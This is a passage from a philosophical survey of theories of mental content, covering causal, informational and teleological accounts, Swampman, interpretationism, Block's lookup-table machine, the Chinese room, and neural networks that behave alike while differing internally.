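The constraints can also conflict, and we then need to explain what makes an interpretation the best one. Hattiangadi argues in *Radical Interpretation and the Aggregation Problem* (2020) that Lewis's interpreter faces a difficulty familiar from voting. Suppose charity ranks three candidate interpretations in the order A, B, C, rationalization ranks them B, C, A, and generativity ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three constraints then rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so majority rule picks no winner. The problem extends beyond majority rule. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can meet a short list of modest conditions, one of which is that no single ranking always prevails.

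Lewis could reply that interpretations satisfy each constraint by degrees, so a large gain in charity could outweigh a slight loss of simplicity. Arrow's theorem does not apply if such degrees are comparable. But something must then determine how to weigh simplicity against charity, and common sense doesn't seem to. If nothing does, the condition that was supposed to state what Karl believes is incomplete, and the indeterminacy may extend well beyond the odd cases Lewis had in mind.

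Robert Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) is the fullest recent defence of this approach. Its main standard is that the correct interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most reasonable, given her experiences and her dispositions to act. Being reasonable, for Williams, takes more than being consistent. Suppose an interpretation gives a woman ordinary beliefs about everything inside a bubble large enough to contain her whole life, and wild beliefs about everything outside it. This interpretation might explain all her actions, but it is not the correct one, because her evidence gives her no reason for the wild beliefs. Williams uses the same idea in place of a general preference for natural properties. A concept that people use to generalise from examples tends to stand for a natural property, because it is reasonable to generalise about those.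 But a concept used to guide blame can stand for moral wrongness, however unnatural that property is.

This makes the conflict between constraints less severe, though reasonable belief and reasonable action can still conflict. It also shows that the approach assumes both facts about what is reasonable and experiences and intentions that already have content. If facts about what is reasonable are not facts about content, Williams has explained belief without semantic vocabulary, but a physicalist will want to know what makes one way of reasoning better than another. An expressivist account of "reasonable" cannot easily help, since it would reintroduce attitudes into the explanation. As for experiences and intentions, a woman's experience must already represent a lion as in front of her before it can give her a reason to run, and her running must already be something she is trying to do. Williams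 gets the content of these states from their biological functions, not from interpretation.

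## Explaining content by causes, information and function

Williams explains the contents of experiences and intentions by their biological functions, so his theory needs an account of content that does not depend on interpretation. Since the 1970s, several philosophers have tried to provide one by looking beyond a creature's behaviour to what causes its inner states, what information those states carry, and which of their past effects explain why the creature has them.

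### Why a list is not an explanation

Hartry Field, in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972), set a standard for such accounts. Tarski had shown how to define truth for certain formal languages in terms of the parts of their sentences. Whether "Schnee ist weiss" is true, for example, depends on what "Schnee" refers to and what "weiss" applies to. Tarski replaced "refers" and "applies" with lists. On the list for German names, N denotes a if and only if N is "Frankreich" and a is France, or N is "Deutschland" and a is Germany, and so on for every name.

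The list contains no semantic words and is right about every name. Field objected that it explains nothing, and compared it to a list of valences. An element's valence is a number that helps chemists predict how it will combine with others. Nineteenth-century chemists could have defined valence by a list that gave potassium +1, sulphur −2 and so on. The list would have been correct, but it would not have explained why potassium has the valence it does. Physicists later explained valence by the structure of atoms. If they had failed, Field argues, scientists would eventually have had to give up either valence or physicalism, and the list would not have helped. If such a list were enough, one could also reconcile witchcraft with physics by listing every pair of witch and victim, as long as witches cast only finitely many spells.

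Field hoped that causal theories of reference would explain "denotes" in physical terms, as atomic structure had explained valence. On Kripke's theory, "Cicero" refers to Cicero because people passed the name down from speakers who knew him. But Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same man as the person they learned it from, and such an intention already has content. Most later theories therefore explain the content of brain states first and the meaning of words afterwards.

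Fodor wrote in 1987 that if aboutness is real, "it must be really something else". He asked for a condition, in nonsemantic and nonintentional terms, that is sufficient for one thing to represent another. According to *Has content been naturalized?*, he also required that a thinker could have one intentional state without any others, which rules out theories like Davidson's that assign beliefs as a group. Boghossian argues in *Naturalizing Content* (1991) that physicalists need such a condition to explain how an arrangement of molecules could guarantee that a person has a particular belief. If beliefs supervene on physical facts, some arrangement guarantees that a person believes Lully was a better composer than Purcell.

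### The frog and the pellet

When something small, dark and moving crosses a frog's field of view, certain cells in its visual system fire (call this state R) and its tongue darts out. In the frog's pond, the small, dark, moving things are mostly flies. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, R occurs and the frog swallows the pellet. It seems natural to say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly.

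According to the simplest causal theory, R represents whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause R, so R represents flies or pellets, and the frog made no mistake. The same reasoning would turn any apparent mistake into a correct representation of something broader. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "fly or pellet". Carnap's account faces the same problem in the example of Karl's fox.

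The problem also arises without mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a question about Fido or an electrode in the brain may cause someone to think of dogs, but the thought is not about questions or electrodes. A fly causes R only by way of reflected light and a pattern on the frog's retina, so a causal theory must also explain why R represents the fly rather than the pattern.

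### Information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske began with what a signal guarantees. Leaving aside what the receiver already knows, his definition is:

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r) = 1.

In words, s is certain to be F, given the signal. This need only hold under suitable background conditions. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell carries the information that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels ring them, a ringing bell no longer carries that information.

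Dretske had reasons for demanding certainty. If a probability of 0.95 were enough, a signal could carry the information that it is raining and the information that the shop is shut, but not the information that both are true, because two independent facts with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of only about 0.90.

Information in this sense cannot be false. If R sometimes occurs because of pellets, the probability of a fly given R is less than 1, so R does not carry the information that there is a fly. At most, it carries the information that there is a fly or a pellet. Dretske first suggested that a state gets its content during a period of learning, and that mistakes become possible afterwards. Fodor replied with the case of a pupil who learns to recognise dogs and then, just after the last lesson, takes a fox for a dog. The fox would have had the same effect during the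 lessons, so we could just as well say that the pupil learned to recognise dogs or foxes. We could try to rule out foxes by saying that the teacher meant the pupil to learn about dogs, but that brings in an intention.

In 1986 Dretske turned to functions. On the revised theory, R represents C if and only if some process such as natural selection or learning recruited R to indicate C and to cause a movement. Since things can fail to perform their functions, this seems to allow for the frog's mistake. But Dretske saw a difficulty, which he illustrated with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean also leads down to oxygen-free mud. Oxygen is fatal to them, and if someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. They have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it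 is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Similarly, R's function may be to indicate flies or to indicate small, dark, moving things. If it is the latter, the frog has made no mistake, because the pellet is a small, dark, moving thing.

Dretske answered at the time that a creature represents something definite only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because then no fixed list of signs could be what its state represents. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, which fixes the list. Dretske later dropped learning as a general requirement for content.

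Dretske's demand for certainty creates another problem. Evolution can recruit R for indicating flies only if R did indicate them, so R must never have occurred without a fly during the period of recruitment. A single drifting seed that made an ancestral frog snap would violate this requirement, unless Dretske could exclude the seed by appealing to background conditions.

To apply Dretske's theory, an investigator would need to know how closely R correlates with flies in the frog's surroundings and which correlation explains why R came to control the tongue. The investigator could not answer either question by watching the frog snap.

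### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to do without functions and ideal conditions. He noticed that mistakes seem to depend on correct uses. A fox can make someone think "dog" only because dogs can, whereas dogs would still make people think "dog" even if foxes never did. On his theory, a mental symbol S means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If anything else causes S, its doing so depends on Xs causing S, and Xs causing S does not depend on it in return.
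3. This dependence holds at a time, rather than being a matter of which connection came first.

The third clause excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. They salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, but salivation does not mean food.

Fodor's test gives a good result for the frog if the only candidates are flies and pellets. A frog with sharper eyes might ignore pellets and still snap at flies, while a frog that no longer responded to flies would presumably ignore pellets too. But flies cause R only because they are small, dark and moving. If all flies turned white, the frog would ignore them and still snap at other small, dark, moving things. The test therefore implies that R represents small, dark, moving things, so the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

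The same reasoning applies to the pattern on the retina. Small, dark, moving things cause R only by producing that pattern, and the pattern would cause R even if something else produced it. Fodor answered that, for people, no fixed set of patterns could be what "cow" means, because almost any sight, sound or smell can lead someone to think of a cow, given suitable beliefs. This answer may not work for frogs, which have few ways of detecting a fly and perhaps no beliefs to add others. Electrodes are a problem for both frogs and people. Adams and Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that an electrode could presumably trigger almost any brain state, and that this would not depend on anything the state represents. If so, the second clause is hardly ever met.

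It is also unclear why the dependence should hold. Foxes make us think "dog" only because dogs do, and the obvious explanation is that the thought means *dog* and foxes look like dogs. But this explanation assumes the meaning that the dependence was supposed to explain.

To use Fodor's theory, an investigator must know which laws connect things in the world with an inner state R, and which of these laws would still hold if others failed. Experiments on the frog could provide some of this knowledge, but a record of its snapping is not enough, because the laws concern what causes R.

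### Biological functions

Kripke argued that nothing in a machine's physical make-up determines whether it is malfunctioning unless someone specifies what it is supposed to do. But biologists seem able to say that a heart is malfunctioning without consulting a designer. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander argue that an organ's function is what earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. As Millikan stresses in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, something can have a function it cannot perform. For example, a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

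Millikan then considers the consumer of a representation, meaning whatever uses it. David Papineau illustrates the idea in *Teleosemantics* with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear one call, which helps if there is a leopard, and look up when they hear another, which helps if there is an eagle. So the first call represents a leopard and the second an eagle.

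Roughly, Millikan's condition is that R represents C if using R could help the consumer's ancestors in the normal way only when C was the case. C must also vary with R according to a rule. This rules out gravity and oxygen, which frogs always needed too but which do not come and go with R. The frog's consumer is its system for catching prey. This system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so R represents frog food. The pellet is not food, so the frog has made a mistake. R does not have to be reliable, because a few real meals can make up for many wasted snaps.

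Neander looks instead at what produces the representation. Her condition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, has two parts. R represents C, and not some nearer link in the causal chain, if:

1. Natural selection favoured the sensory system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer link, that was because responding to the nearer link was a means of responding to C, and not vice versa.

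The first part excludes food. A frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutritional value, so selection could not have favoured them for responding to it. The second part excludes the pattern on the retina, since the frog responds to things in front of it by means of that pattern. R therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the frog is right about the pellet. The frog can still make mistakes, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

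Paul Pietroski illustrated the difference between the two theories with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives them an inner state, B, in response to red. They enjoy being in this state and climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Neander's theory, B represents red. On Millikan's, it represents the absence of snorf, although the kimu may never have seen one and would walk into a crowd of snorf if the snorf carried a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it, since otherwise no tortoise could represent something as food.

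Fodor objected that all theories of this kind leave content indeterminate, because natural selection cannot separate features that always occur together. If the flies in a pond are all small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is, a frog does equally well by snapping at flies or at small, dark, moving things. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait for the properties that actually cause its success, as it favoured hearts for pumping rather than thumping. But R succeeded both because it responded to small, dark things and because it got frogs food. Millikan and Neander each pick a different one of these causes, and biology does not obviously favour either choice. Papineau and Dennett think that there may be no fact about which is right for a frog. That seems acceptable, since frogs may not have thoughts as definite as "fly". It would be harder to accept about a person who can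 tell a fly from a pellet and has words for both.

Both theories require an investigator to study evolutionary history. On Millikan's theory, the investigator needs to find out what made acting on R successful. On Neander's, the investigator needs to find out what the sensory system responds to, which the pellet experiment helps to show, and whether selection favoured that response.

### Functions from learning

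Thoughts about democracy or quarks are not themselves products of natural selection, but Millikan argues that they can still have functions, because a mechanism with a general function can give its products more specific ones. An octopus's camouflage mechanism, for example, produces a pattern whose function is to match the patch of seabed the octopus is on, even if no octopus has been there before. Similarly, a mechanism for recognising faces can produce a state whose function is to recognise one particular person.

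Nicholas Shea developed a broader account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He begins with outcomes that a system produces in response to a range of inputs and in varied circumstances. Producing such an outcome is one of the system's functions if the system was designed to do so, or if it has become stable through natural selection, through learning from feedback or by helping the organism to survive. If a toad stops snapping at bees after one stings it, the state that now stops its tongue acquired its function within the toad's lifetime.

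On Shea's account, a component R of the system represents C if R correlates with C and this correlation directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. In the frog, R correlates with both food and small, dark, moving things. The correlation with food directly explains how the frog feeds itself, whereas the correlation with small, dark, moving things explains it only because such things are usually food. Shea's condition therefore seems to imply that R represents food, and so misrepresents the pellet.

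Some representations depend on a match in structure instead of a correlation. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat is at rest, the cells can also fire in sequences that trace routes through its surroundings, because the links between cells match the layout of the places. If the rat uses this match to choose a route, the cells represent where the places are in relation to one another. The match alone is not enough, because almost any collection of things matches some other collection under some scheme.

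To apply Shea's theory, an investigator must identify the system's internal components, work out the steps by which they produce behaviour, and measure how they relate to the world. The investigator must then find out what made the behaviour stable. This can be a history of learning, which someone can observe, unlike the behaviour of ancestral frogs.

### Swampman

Davidson supplied the best-known objection to theories based on history. In a passage from 1987 that Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds* (1996), lightning destroys Davidson's body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into a physical replica of him, called Swampman. The replica moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson held that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes, and that the replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place".

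If functions come from selection or learning, Swampman has none when he appears. His heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and on Dretske's, Millikan's and Neander's theories his brain states represent nothing. On Shea's theory they also represent nothing at first, but Swampman can acquire functions because he soon starts to learn from feedback and to keep himself alive. On Fodor's original theory, Swampman has thoughts immediately, because the same laws govern his brain as governed Davidson's.

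Everyone can agree that Swampman does not remember Davidson's wedding, but it seems hard to deny that he sees a car coming when he jumps out of its way. Dretske tried to weaken this intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, identical except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level in the tank. We would be tempted to call the gauge broken, but nobody designed it to do anything. Perhaps we make the same mistake about Swampman because everything we have met that looks designed has a history of design or selection.

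Millikan's main reply is that she wants to find out what beliefs are, as chemists found out what water is, rather than analyse what people mean by "belief". People in 1700 might have called XYZ water, and they would have been wrong. Similarly, Swampman can look like a thinker without being one, and what people feel inclined to say about him does not settle whether he is one. Biologists already classify some things by history, as when they assign animals to species by descent.

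The reply is a fair defence against intuitions, but the comparison with water is less helpful than it looks. XYZ and water behave as they do for different reasons, whereas the same kind of brain state explains why Davidson and Swampman jump. Some philosophers conclude that psychology should classify states by their present causal powers. Millikan's defenders can answer that this would be strange in biology, where a failed kidney is still a kidney. If psychology needs a similar distinction between working and failing, Swampman is not a good enough reason to reject the theory.

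### Whether anyone could recognise a correct theory

Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* criticizes theories on which a symbol means whatever would cause it in a special situation where nothing else could. He argues that Fodor's theory is a disguised version of such a theory, because it depends on the nearest possible world in which the symbol has only one cause.

Boghossian's first objection uses an imaginary liquid, ABC, that is chemically different from water. People could tell the two apart only in gravity so strong that it would kill them before they could make the measurement. In any situation we could be in, ABC would cause us to think "water" if water would. Fodor's theory therefore implies that "water" applies to ABC too. Yet "water" seems to apply only to the kind of stuff that makes up most of our samples, even if we couldn't detect the difference. Fodor added that for a symbol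 to apply to something, that thing must actually have caused some uses of the symbol. Boghossian replied that traces of ABC in our lakes could have caused some uses of "water", but they would still be impurities, just as fool's gold is not gold.

His second objection is that any belief can depend on others. A man in Australia sees a currawong, a black and white bird, and thinks "magpie" because he believes that there are no currawongs in Australia. Someone else thinks "magpie" because the Pope said the bird was one. A situation in which only magpies could cause the thought must exclude every such combination of background beliefs, and the possible combinations are endless. Even if someone found a correct physical description of that situation, Boghossian argues, nobody could verify that it was correct, because to check that a physical situation excludes a belief, one must already know what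 physical conditions that belief requires. Loewer had made a related objection to Dretske in 1987.

The second objection develops a point that Chisholm and Davidson had already made about behaviour, and is strong against any theory that explains human beliefs one at a time. It has less force against Neander and Shea, who do not need a situation in which only one thing can cause a state, though neither has yet explained how to get from simple representations to thoughts about magpies. The claim about verification also seems too demanding. Physicists accepted the atomic explanation of valence because it explained so much, without first ruling out every possible exception. A theory of content could be accepted in the same way, but so far the theories disagree even about what the frog represents.

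### Consciousness as the source of content

Swampman also raises a question about consciousness. Many philosophers think that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on the state of their body at that time. If so, Swampman has a sensation of red when he looks at a tomato, and it presumably seems to him that something is red. If it does seem that way to him, he has an intentional state. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that Swampman is conscious.

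Others conclude that consciousness is the source of content. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended this view, known as phenomenal intentionality, in 2002, and Angela Mendelovici developed it in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018). Mendelovici argues that theories based on causes or functions give the wrong contents for some experiences. When we see a tomato, our experience tracks how its surface reflects light of different wavelengths, but we seem to see a simple, uniform red. Perhaps nothing has that colour, and our experience is always mistaken about it. A theory that takes content from what a state normally tracks can hardly allow for such constant error.

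The view fits the intuition about Swampman, but it has difficulty explaining the beliefs people hold while asleep or thinking of something else. Its defenders say that such beliefs have content only through their links to conscious states, or have no content of their own. Twin Earth is also a problem, because thinking about H2O and thinking about XYZ presumably feel the same. The view meets Fodor's demand only if someone can explain consciousness physically. To apply the view, an investigator would have to know whether a system is conscious and what its experience is like, which records of its behaviour or wiring can't establish without a further theory.

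### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan rejects the assumption that some relation must make a state represent what it does. She sets out her view most fully in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) and summarises it in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. According to Egan, the same kind of brain state could have had a different content or none, and people attribute content for particular purposes, as a "gloss" (an informal description) of something that is not itself intentional.

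In her account, a scientist explains a capacity by finding the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. One mechanism in early vision takes in the intensity of light at each point of an image and computes how quickly that intensity changes from point to point. The scientist also needs facts about the environment, such as the fact that sharp changes in light usually occur at the edges of objects. The function and these facts together explain how the animal finds edges. Calling the mechanism's state a representation of an edge helps connect the mechanism with the ability to see and lets the scientist call some of its outputs mistakes, but it adds no further cause to the explanation.

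Egan accepts that R correlates with flies, frog food and small, dark, moving things. Scientists may say that it represents flies if they are studying the frog's place in its environment, food if they are explaining how it survives, or small, dark, moving things if they want to know how the mechanism works. Whether the frog's response to the pellet is a mistake depends on which they choose. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she argues that none of the theories based on information or function picks out contents as definite as we ordinarily assume. The fact that these theories assign different contents to R is some evidence for her view.

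One reader of Egan's summary objected that describing something as a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it, so the gloss comes first. Egan replied that scientists do start from an ability described in intentional terms, but their explanation of it need not be intentional. This seems right. Similarly, one can explain in chemical terms why a cake tastes good. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* raises the separate worry that if content explains nothing, there is little reason to posit representations at all, and one might as well say that some kinds of cognition have no content.

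The view is harder to defend when Egan applies it to people. It holds that a state has content only relative to somebody's purposes, but those purposes have content too, presumably only relative to further purposes. Egan can say that no attribution of content needs a deeper foundation, but then she has given up Fodor's project. An investigator who takes her approach still has a good deal to discover, including which function the mechanism computes, how its parts compute it, and why that works in its usual environment. The investigator must then choose the description of content that best suits the question, and more facts about the frog would not settle that choice.

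## Whether systems that behave alike can differ in what they represent

Egan lets an investigator's purposes settle what a state represents. Daniel Dennett also ties belief to the attempt to explain a system, but he leaves the investigator less choice, because only some attributions of belief predict what the system does. If successful prediction is all it takes to have a belief, then two systems that would behave alike in every circumstance have the same beliefs, however different they are inside. Philosophers have imagined systems that seem to be counterexamples, and researchers have built small neural networks that raise the same problem.

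### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer. The player could predict its next move from the physical stance, by tracing currents through the circuits. From the design stance, the player would work through the program's instructions and assume every part does its job. Both methods would take far too long. From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer has the goal of winning and information about the position, works out the best move and expects the computer to make it. This is quicker but riskier, since the prediction fails if the computer breaks down or the program plays badly.

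In 1971 Dennett claimed only that people can predict and explain such a computer's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, not that it really has beliefs. He added that successful predictions do not confirm any particular account of its inner design.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs are real in the way that patterns are. Suppose 900 dots are arranged in ten rows that alternate ten black dots with ten white ones, except that a few dots are the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the alternation and listing the exceptions takes fewer, as long as there are few exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

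Talk of beliefs can greatly shorten a description. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to one simple rule, and a huge arrangement of cells could in principle work as a chess computer. One could predict its behavior by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method sometimes fails, but it saves so much work that it must rely on a pattern in the cells. Dennett concludes that beliefs are "quite real enough to call real" as long as talk of them predicts this well.

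Dennett accepts the surprising consequence that two conflicting interpretations of a person may describe equally real patterns, with no deeper fact to settle which beliefs she has. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both usually predict her behaviour correctly, and each treats his own failures as noise. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count this as one more exception, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett grants that a close look at her last moments would favour Brown, but says that anyone who goes into such detail has left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. This is true, but it doesn't explain why facts about her brain should be irrelevant to what she believed.

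### What a chatbot wants

Views like Dennett's are called interpretationism, and Davidson and Lewis held versions of it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald describe it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, a belief or desire need not correspond to any particular inner state. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman give an interpretationist account of a chatbot's desires in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025).

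Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cake recipe and mentions a nut allergy. The chatbot leaves out the ground almonds, and when the user suggests marzipan, it warns against it. One can predict both replies by assuming that the chatbot believes marzipan contains nuts and wants either to help the user or to get the user's approval. These two hypotheses predict different replies when the user shows it a bad poem and hopes for praise. An interpretationist tests both hypotheses on many such cases, including ones that nobody has yet put to the chatbot, and attributes whichever desire predicts its replies better. That attribution probably holds only for the chatbot in its usual role, since the same model will write as a pirate or a murderer if a user asks it to.

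DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that this approach attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Interpretationists may not mind, since, as Lederman and Mahowald point out, their definition allows very simple creatures to have attitudes and does not require consciousness or intelligence. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act, because they look for more than good predictions. A critic who wants to show that behaviour is not enough needs a system that behaves as richly as a person but clearly lacks a mind.

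### A table of conversations

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses by looking up stored conversations. Programmers go through every conversation that two people could type in an hour, taking turns of one sentence each, and keep those in which the second party always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When somebody types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

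Block describes a machine that replies sensibly for an hour to anything anyone types. He concludes that it still "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The man's brilliant play is not evidence of his own brilliance.

Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store far more conversations than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations. If the programmers stored only one reply to each remark, only the other person's fifty sentences would vary, but that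 would still leave (10^15)^50 = 10^750 conversations.

Whether this matters depends on what the behaviourist claims. Block was arguing against behaviourists who hold that being able to reply sensibly is all there is to thinking. A machine that replied sensibly without thinking would refute them even if the laws of physics ruled it out, because their claim is about what thinking is. A more modest behaviourist might claim only that, in our universe, whatever can converse sensibly for an hour does so by thinking, and the table is no counterexample to that.

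The count gives the modest claim some support. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits, far too few to hold the table. If it can converse sensibly for an hour about whatever people choose, it must use a more compact method. But there may be many such methods, and the conversation alone does not show which one the model uses.

A behaviourist could also amend the definition of thinking to rule out any search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that this concedes his point, since the definition now mentions what goes on inside the system. He allows that Martians whose psychology is very different from ours could be intelligent, and claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies does not count as thinking.

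His conclusion is about intelligence, but the machine raises a similar doubt about representation. Its sentences are about Madrid because the programmers wrote them in English, so their aboutness is derived. It is harder to find anything in the machine that represents Madrid in its own right. If someone changes one stored reply to "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", the machine prints it at one point in one conversation, and all its other conversations stay the same. A person who came to believe it would answer differently in countless conversations. Yet on Dennett's criterion the machine seems to have Aunt Bertha's beliefs, because those beliefs predict its replies. Dennett could object that the predictions fail after an hour, but the programmers could store replies for a conversation of any fixed length, and people can't converse forever either.

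### The Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle argued that running a program is never sufficient for understanding, whether the program is a lookup table or something else. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules for matching shapes with other shapes and passes out what Chinese speakers take to be fluent answers. He does everything that a computer running the program would do, but he does not understand Chinese.

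According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as no single neuron understands English. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders can reply that his brain would then support two sets of beliefs. The answer to "Where were you born?" might be Shanghai in Chinese and Leeds in English. Two believers in one body is a strange idea, but Searle rules it out only by assuming that the man would understand whatever a system inside him understands.

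The Chinese room is less persuasive than Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table. Anyone can see how the table produces the replies and that nothing in it resembles reasoning, whereas Searle's rulebook could describe almost any process, including a simulation of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Block suspected that a particle-by-particle simulation of a philosopher would not be doing philosophy, but he offered this as an opinion that needed more discussion.

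### The same inside, in different surroundings

If Block is right, content may depend on inner organisation as well as behaviour. Putnam's Twin Earth suggests that even both together don't determine it. In his fullest version, from 1975, the year is 1750 and no chemist on either planet knows what water is made of. Oscar, on Earth, has a twin on Twin Earth who matches him particle for particle, apart from the water in their bodies. They have the same inner organisation and the same dispositions, but Oscar's word "water" is about H2O and his twin's is about XYZ.

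Behaviourists can resist the Twin Earth argument by describing behaviour more broadly. Oscar fetches H2O from the well and his twin fetches XYZ. If behaviour includes dealings with particular things and substances, the twins behave differently, and the behaviourist has nothing to explain. The example still counts against anyone who limits behaviour to bodily movements or, for a chatbot, to strings of characters. Another response distinguishes the narrow content that the twins share, roughly "the clear liquid in the rivers around here", from their wide contents, which differ because their surroundings do.

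The example also applies to language models. If people on the two planets had written exactly the same texts, two models trained on them in the same way, one on each planet, would have identical weights. Whether one model's sentences would be about H2O and the other's about XYZ depends on whether a model can inherit the reference of its words from the people who wrote its training text.

### Two networks that add

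It is easy to construct two real systems that give the same output for every input but differ inside, whereas Block's machine is impossible to build and no one can visit Twin Earth. Each of the following networks takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and calculates the values of two hidden units, the units between input and output. It then multiplies each hidden value by an output weight and adds the results.

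Network A's hidden units have the values x1 and x2, and its output weights are 1 and 1. Network B's hidden units have the values x1 + x2 and x2, and its output weights are 1 and 0. Both networks output x1 + x2 on every input. On (3, 4), for example, A computes 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7 and B computes 7 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 7. But only B has a hidden unit whose value is always x1 + x2. B's other hidden unit doesn't affect the output, because its output weight is 0.

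Suppose two networks that behave alike take as inputs the numbers of coins in two pockets. The networks might differ in what they represent, or they might represent the same thing in different formats, as "7" and "VII" do.

One reason to think the difference is only one of format is that the hidden layers carry the same information. Subtracting B's second value from its first, 7 minus 4, gives the first number, and adding A's values gives the sum. The layers as wholes are also accurate in the same circumstances. A's values are accurate if the first pocket holds three coins and the second holds four, and B's are accurate if there are seven coins in total and four are in the second pocket.

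However, the individual units differ. If B's first unit has the value 8 when the pockets hold three and four coins, it misrepresents the total, which no unit in A can do. B's second unit also has no effect on the output. On Millikan's theory a representation needs a consumer, and on Shea's it must help explain how the system achieves some outcome, so on both theories this unit represents nothing. B's hidden layer then represents only that there are seven coins, while A's represents how they are divided between the pockets. Dennett made a similar distinction in 1971, using the example of a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheikh possesses the information in it only in a weak sense, because he cannot use it to decide what to do.

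If an internal state represents something only when the system uses it, and if networks as simple as A and B represent anything at all, then two systems can give the same output for every input and still differ in what they represent. If a state only needs to carry information to represent something, A and B differ only in format.

Dennett might say there is no fact to find here. In *Real Patterns* he mentions two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its outputs are errors. He holds that there is no answer to which program it is really running. But anyone who can read the weights of A and B can tell which network is which.

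### How much the inside can vary

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom of this kind linear networks with one hidden layer have. Such a network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W1 to get the hidden values h = W1x, then multiplies those by a second matrix W2 to get the output W2W1x. Suppose a matrix Q has an inverse, Q⁻¹, which undoes its effect. Replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ changes the hidden values from h to Qh but leaves the output the same, because W2Q⁻¹QW1x = W2W1x. Making this change to network A, with a Q whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1), gives network B.

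Braun and colleagues chose weights for a network that had to link items to their places in a hierarchy. The hidden values, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant, and the network still did the task perfectly. They also altered the weights of a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies images of handwritten digits. Its hidden values for 1,024 of the images then formed a picture of two elephants, but it still classified every image in its training set as it had before.

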